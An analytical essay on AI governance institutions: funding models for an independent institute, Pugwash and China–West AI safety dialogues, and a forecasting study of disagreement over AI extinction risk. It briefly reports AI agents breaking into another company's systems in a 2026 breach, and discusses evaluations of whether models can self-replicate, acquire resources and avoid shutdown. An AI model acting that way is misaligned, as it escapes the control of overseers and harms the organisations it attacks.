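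This is an advantage, but it limits what the institute could settle. Wallsten wants it to analyse incidents and produce "shared facts" about them, but its scholars would depend on what others chose to disclose, as the UN scientific panel did after the Hugging Face breach. They could use public documents to compare companies' safety plans, but they would often need internal records to find out whether a company had followed its plan when following it was expensive.

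### Why Wallsten rejects the existing hosts

Wallsten considers new government bodies too fragile to house the institute. The US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 inside the national standards agency, had a budget of only $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary called its earlier mission "censorship". Wallsten describes the change as a complete turn from safety to deregulation.

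That claim is a little too strong. Wallsten's appendix lists the centre's current work as setting standards and identifying risks, and a draft federal bill from June 2026 would have the centre license the organisations that assess frontier models. Wallsten also says the British institute suffered a similar fate when it became the AI Security Institute, although it still tests frontier models and runs the Alignment Project. But the American case shows that a new administration can change an institute's purpose without closing it. Companies and critics that had come to trust the old institute would then have to decide whether to trust the new one.

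Universities offer more distance from politics, but they have internal politics. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was among the most influential research groups on AI governance, and its annual income had grown from about £1 million to several million, largely from philanthropists. The philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money in 2020, declined to renew contracts in 2023, and closed it in April 2024. Wallsten blames a mismatch between a large, externally funded centre and a faculty built around degree programmes. The institute also attributed its closure to administrative friction, though Wallsten's appendix mentions that some accounts cite controversies about its director. If those accounts are right, the case is weaker evidence about universities in general.

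Wallsten objects that industry-funded bodies, such as the Partnership on AI, drift towards whatever their members can agree on. Relying on one foundation is also risky, even if it means well. A research centre at Georgetown University depends heavily on a single philanthropic funder, and much of the centre's work could end if the funder changed its priorities. Wallsten therefore wants a freestanding institute, away from Washington and Brussels, with an endowment that donors could not take back. Donors would also have no board seats and no veto.

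### Three ways to raise $12 million

An endowment is capital that an institution invests so that it can spend a small share each year. To find the endowment it needs, the institution divides its annual budget by the share it spends. A $12 million budget requires $240 million at 5% and $300 million at 4%. Wallsten suggests $250 million, which would provide $12.5 million a year at 5% but only $10 million at 4%.

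The lower spending rate is safer because the capital has to keep up with rising costs. If inflation is 2.5%, the investments must earn about 7.5% a year to support 5% spending indefinitely. If a $240 million endowment lost a quarter of its value, spending 5% would provide $9 million a year instead of $12 million. If AI companies donated their own shares, the institute's income would depend on the success of the companies it studied until the trustees sold the shares.

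Raising the capital is hard. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, the independent research centre that Wallsten takes as a model, hoped for $300 million. Forty years later, the institute operates on $9 million to $11 million a year and often runs a deficit.

A body without an endowment could rely on annual gifts. The table shows a hypothetical example in which five donors together give $12 million, first without a limit and then with a rule that no donor may provide more than 25%.

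| Invented donor | Gift with no cap | Gift with a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4.80 million (40%) | $3.00 million (25%) |
| B | $3.00 million (25%) | $3.00 million (25%) |
| C | $1.80 million (15%) | $2.40 million (20%) |
| D | $1.44 million (12%) | $2.04 million (17%) |
| E | $0.96 million (8%) | $1.56 million (13%) |
| Left if A leaves | $7.20 million | $9.00 million |

Without the cap, the body would lose $4.8 million if A left, as much as Wallsten's entire research budget, including scholars, visitors and data. The cap would reduce the loss to $3 million, the cost of the fourteen resident scholars, but the body still could not carry on as before.

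The cap also works only if the smaller donors, C, D and E, can give another $1.8 million between them. If they keep giving $4.2 million in total, the budget cannot exceed $8.4 million, because A and B may provide at most half of it. The rule would then cost the body $3.6 million even if no donor left. If one did leave, the four remaining donors could satisfy a 25% cap only by all giving the same amount, so the charter would need to suspend the rule while the body looked for a fifth donor.

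Under a levy, five companies would together owe the same $12 million by law, so A could not withhold its share over a report it disliked. If A went out of business, the administrator could draw on its reserve and then raise the other four companies' fees by two-thirds to restore the full $12 million. But if the legislature repealed the levy, the body would lose all of its income at once.

### Who would control the levy

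A levy therefore makes independence depend on politicians instead of the companies. Illinois has shown that a legislature will order companies to undergo audits. But making them pay for an assessor they cannot choose is a bigger demand, and they would have good reason to lobby against it every year. A government friendly to the companies could also keep the levy and appoint undemanding people to run it, which would attract less attention than repeal.

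The accounting board has this weakness too. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and can remove them, and it removed the chair in 2021, a few months after a new president took office. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body for AI could sit outside government, as the American accreditor of engineering degrees does. However, they also want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's fees and budget, and that body could underfund the assessors. They ask for an "independently selected" committee to assign the work but do not settle who should select it.

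For efficiency, they would also house the fund administrator within the oversight body, under separate governance. The same institution would then contain both the people who decide which assessors qualify and those who decide which get work. Assessors would no longer have to please the companies, but they would depend on this institution's approval. Hiding the findings from the administrator helps, but the oversight body sees them all, and its reviews of an assessor's past work would influence who gets the next job.

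Changing who pays for AI testing would also leave the work to the same few qualified evaluators, who would still have close ties to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators with financial conflicts to step aside, but say that political and ideological conflicts need more research. They have an interest of their own, since all four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and a levy would bring a lot of money into their field.

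Assessments may be too slow to keep up with new models. Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading companies release a new model about every two months. Bidding, assignment, arguments over access and the company's right to reply could easily take longer. The administrator could reduce the delay by assigning each company an assessor for a year or two before rotating assessors, though an assessor might grow too friendly with the company in that time.

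### Who would answer for the endowment

An endowment is safe from annual lobbying, but its founders' choices are hard to undo. Wallsten cites research showing that the people who create an institution influence it most at the start, when they write its rules. Under the plan, two or three frontier companies and one or two foundations would pay to set up the first board. The board would choose the director, who would recruit the first scholars, and these early appointments could define the institute's outlook for a decade or more. Donors would still have influence over the first board even if a rule barred them from holding seats. The plan does not guarantee the companies' critics a role in this process.

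The timing is also awkward, because Wallsten would raise the endowment during the institute's first two years and use its early research to win over donors. The scholars would therefore have to impress the companies they were studying while setting the institute's direction. It would be safer for donors to commit the full sum before the institute published its first paper, though they might reasonably hesitate to give $250 million to an institute that had produced nothing.

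Once the institute had its money, nobody outside it could make the trustees do anything. Unlike a boundary organisation in Guston's sense, which answers to both sides, it would answer to neither. Wallsten admits that RAND had enormous influence without democratic oversight, and that its faith in rational behaviour contributed to disastrous mistakes in Vietnam.

Wallsten also seriously considers that the whole idea may be wrong. AI governance might need only better use of existing designs, such as the certification systems for aircraft and ships. Several institutes with different outlooks might do better than one. Or the problem may be too poorly defined for any institute to solve, in which case governments will have to improvise, as they did with the internet. Wallsten's main reply is that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while the lack of a necessary one could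 cost far more. This is a fair argument for trying, although one could make it for almost any cheap institution. It also leaves out the other work that fourteen able people would have to give up, in a field where Wallsten says talent is scarce.

Wallsten proposes redesigning or closing the institute if its research has not demonstrably informed a single decision by a government or company after five years. Reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival would judge its work. But a permanent endowment makes closure unlikely, because the trustees would have to vote to abolish an institute that could afford to continue.

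The founders could deal with this by planning to spend all the money by a set date. If the investments only kept pace with inflation, $240 million would pay for $12 million of work a year, in today's money, for twenty years. No donor could interrupt the work in that time, and afterwards the institute would have to persuade someone that it deserved more money.

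## Private dialogues and adversarial collaboration on AI risk

An institute with secure funding and a well-chosen board would still have to decide how its opposing parties should argue with each other. One method is private dialogue, in which people from rival camps meet in the hope that they will speak more frankly if nobody can quote them. Another is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design a study to find what evidence would change their minds.

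### The Pugwash conferences

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Seven were American and three Soviet. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a conference in a manifesto two years earlier, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had a summer home in the village, paid for the meeting. Later conferences kept much the same rules. The organisers invited people as individuals, kept reporters out of the sessions, and asked participants not to reveal afterwards who had said what.

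An American physicist could therefore admit that a US position was weak without the press reporting the admission. Some participants had enough influence in government for such admissions to matter. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference of 1960 shortly before becoming President Kennedy's science adviser. In 1967 two French participants carried messages from Henry Kissinger to the North Vietnamese government, although no peace talks followed.

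The best evidence that the conferences influenced arms control comes from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments were stuck over how to detect underground explosions, because the Soviet Union disliked foreign inspectors. At a conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations. In a letter to Kennedy that December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept a few such stations. But the governments could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

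American scientists also used the conferences to argue that missile defences would lead both sides to build more missiles. The Soviet premier rejected this argument in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped change Soviet policy. They probably did, though the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign, including the cost of its own defences and the prospect of American ones.

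Critics saw the conferences as a Soviet propaganda tool, and in the early 1960s the staff of a US Senate subcommittee argued this in a long analysis. Eaton made the charge easier to believe by praising Soviet leaders and accepting the Lenin Peace Prize, and the organisers looked for other funding. The Communist Party decided which Soviet scientists could travel, so the rule that everyone spoke as an individual meant much less for them than for the Americans.

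The critics were right that the Soviet government used the conferences to promote its positions. But officials were more likely to listen to a scientist they trusted enough to send abroad. A dissident would have spoken more freely in the sessions but would have had no influence in Moscow afterwards. Organisers of a private dialogue between rival governments today also have to choose between participants who can speak freely and participants whose governments are likely to listen to them.

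### Dialogues between China and the West

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, organises them. The September 2024 meeting took place in Venice, in a building belonging to the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen. IT-Online lists the institute as a partner for that meeting.

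The participants include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also mentions Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to FAR.AI's web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton signed the second and third.

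The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) held four meetings from 2023 to 2025 and published a statement from each. The first, from a meeting near Oxford, called for global action on AI safety. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice, they discussed enforcement. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance, as Noema explains. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with misaligned systems.

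Leading Chinese and Western scientists accept the same red lines, which is useful to know because each government could otherwise tell its public that the other side would never agree. But these scientists already agreed that AI might be extremely dangerous. The dialogues' stated purpose is to mitigate extreme risks, so people who think those risks are exaggerated, or who care more about discrimination or lost jobs, have little reason to attend. Bengio also signed the red lines, so the dialogues do not independently confirm the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's findings.

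Singapore's government organised a more official exchange between scientists in May 2026. The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The exchange aimed to increase investment in safety research, so it also started from a shared concern. Both exchanges help with rivalry between countries, but they aren't designed for the dispute over how worried anyone should be.

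### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, studied that dispute in a 2022 tournament where specialists and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, estimated the chances of various disasters. The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

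Some readers thought the two sides had simply not talked enough, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it. The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

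The participants discussed their forecasts online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each sceptic also had a video call with someone from the concerned group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table shows each group's forecasts.

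| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, but three of the six attributed this to how politicians and the public had responded to AI after GPT-4's release that spring. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

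Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the remaining gap, since by the end each group could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed one exception. The sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Only one concerned participant had made the argument in those terms, though, so the sceptics may not have missed much.

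The study's design was less balanced than its numbers. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for it and recommended or approved the concerned experts. Its staff also suggested reading on AI risk for the sceptics, who attended question sessions with experts from the foundation, Google DeepMind and a British government research agency. The foundation's researchers would also decide whether AI had caused the catastrophe. Most of this favoured the concerned side, which makes it more striking that the sceptics barely changed their views.

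### How a crux works

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

Many questions that sound relevant are not cruxes. In an example from the data notes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve saw a 15% chance both that AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, and would not change that estimate if both happened.

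The strongest crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and used the median pair to illustrate the typical effect.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
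|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |

Each person's present forecast has to equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is. For Yael:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

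Yael therefore cannot expect to become more or less worried on average, but does expect to move, either up by 7.6 percentage points or down by 3.5. The average size of these moves, weighted by their probabilities, is about 4.8 points. Blake would move by at most 0.02 points.

To estimate the effect on their disagreement, the researchers combined the two forecasts of METR's finding into a single probability of about 22%. If METR finds the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael will widen to 30.3 points, and if it does not, the gap will narrow to 19.2:

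0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

The gap is now 22.7 points, so the expected reduction is about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues put it at 1.2 points, about 5% of the gap.

That is a small result for eight weeks of work. Blake and Yael will most likely move closer because Yael grows less worried as years pass without the dangerous abilities appearing, rather than because each moves toward the other. If METR does find those abilities, the two will disagree more than before.

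Arithmetic also limits how far any question can be expected to move a sceptic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, because that possibility alone would account for the full 0.1%. The small expected effects therefore do not prove that the sceptics are stubborn. Real events could still move them a great deal. If METR found the abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%.

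### Different evidence for different people

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The table gives the median forecasts for five of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
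| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all. This may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But it is awkward for a neutral forum, because a panel of respected experts will mainly persuade the people who already respected them.

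The groups disagreed sharply over whether the American government would make testing compulsory, but the answer would not have changed the median forecast of catastrophe in either group. The same was true of faster American economic growth. A forum could spend a year settling either question without changing the dispute over catastrophe.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing some very bad outcome in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while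 the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. No forecasting question that resolves by 2030 could do much to settle which starting point is better.

### What has happened since

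AI has since settled one of the questions in the table by solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had not expected this until about 2054. Both groups had thought a solution unlikely before 2030, though the sceptics had rated it more likely than the concerned group did. Their forecasts imply that the result should barely change what either group thinks about catastrophe.

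Another question is whether an AI system in 2030 will forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a statistically insignificant margin. The question remains formally open, but both groups' forecasts now look low.

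The Hugging Face breach of summer 2026 shows how hard it is to write a question that real events will resolve. One question in the study was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, and the list of qualifying behaviour includes hacking without instructions. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but people could still argue over whether stopping a training run counts as disabling the system. The breach does not settle the METR question either, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

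A crux helps only if both sides trust whoever will answer it, and the participants could not have foreseen in 2023 that trust in METR would also become a problem. METR now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which can redact its reports, and critics dispute its independence. Sceptics could question a finding of dangerous abilities by pointing to METR's ties to people who worry about catastrophe, while critics of the companies could question a finding of no such abilities by pointing to the redactions.

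Todd also compares recent AI progress with forecasts made for LEAP, a later panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public run by the same institute. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and it did so in April. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a top score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

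The earlier tournament showed the same tendency. Its experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and its superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system reached that standard in 2025 (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026).

This record should make people less willing to defer to superforecasters about how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe. The sceptics' case rested partly on the difficulty of killing everyone and on society's ability to respond, and benchmark scores measure neither. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, which fits the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly. But people who thought dangerous AI was centuries away, partly because they expected slow progress, now have less reason to think so. Todd's comparison is also informal and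 covers 18 months of a dispute about the next 75 years.

### Candour and legitimacy

The International Dialogues publish who signed a statement but keep the discussion private, so outsiders cannot tell which objections people raised or why they dropped them. In their adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues instead published the forecasts and many of the arguments but gave the participants aliases.

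Keeping a discussion secret helps people who could get into trouble for what they say. A scientist at a Chinese university or an engineer at a frontier company may know exactly where an official position is weak, but will not say so in front of reporters. But people who were not invited cannot check whether anyone argued for them, and may suspect the worst. The public hearings on dams at least let affected people hear their case made. Open consultation can also reveal disagreements that a joint statement would hide. Before one international AI meeting in summer 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that governments were the only group to put help building AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

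Aliases also protect candour, and they let outsiders examine the arguments. However, nobody outside the study can ask Blake or Yael in 2031 whether they changed their forecasts as promised. To hold participants to their cruxes, a forum would have to publish their names, and some of the most useful participants would then refuse to join.

Adversarial collaboration rarely ends a dispute even in ordinary science. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had tried it whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought they had learned the conditions under which each theory held. Tetlock, who also helped run the AI study, is a leading advocate of the method, so these modest figures are unlikely to reflect a bias against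 it.

Better questions might do more, though they are hard to write. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR described a survey on how AI might speed up AI research. It could not find a benchmark that fairly compared very different models, so it relied instead on what a hypothetical panel of experts would decide.

AI may reduce the work of finding cruxes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instructs language models to break a question into parts and pick out those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. It is less clear how well AI can estimate what would follow if a particular event happened, and Alexander (2026) lists this among the open problems in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A forum could use AI to test thousands of candidate questions before asking busy people to spend an hour on each. But critics would have good reason to object if the forum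 used a frontier company's model to decide which questions about that company mattered.

People who disagree about the odds may also be able to agree on what to do. One sceptic in the study thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The median sceptic put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. The researchers measured how far these forecasts converged but did not test whether the two groups could agree on a policy.
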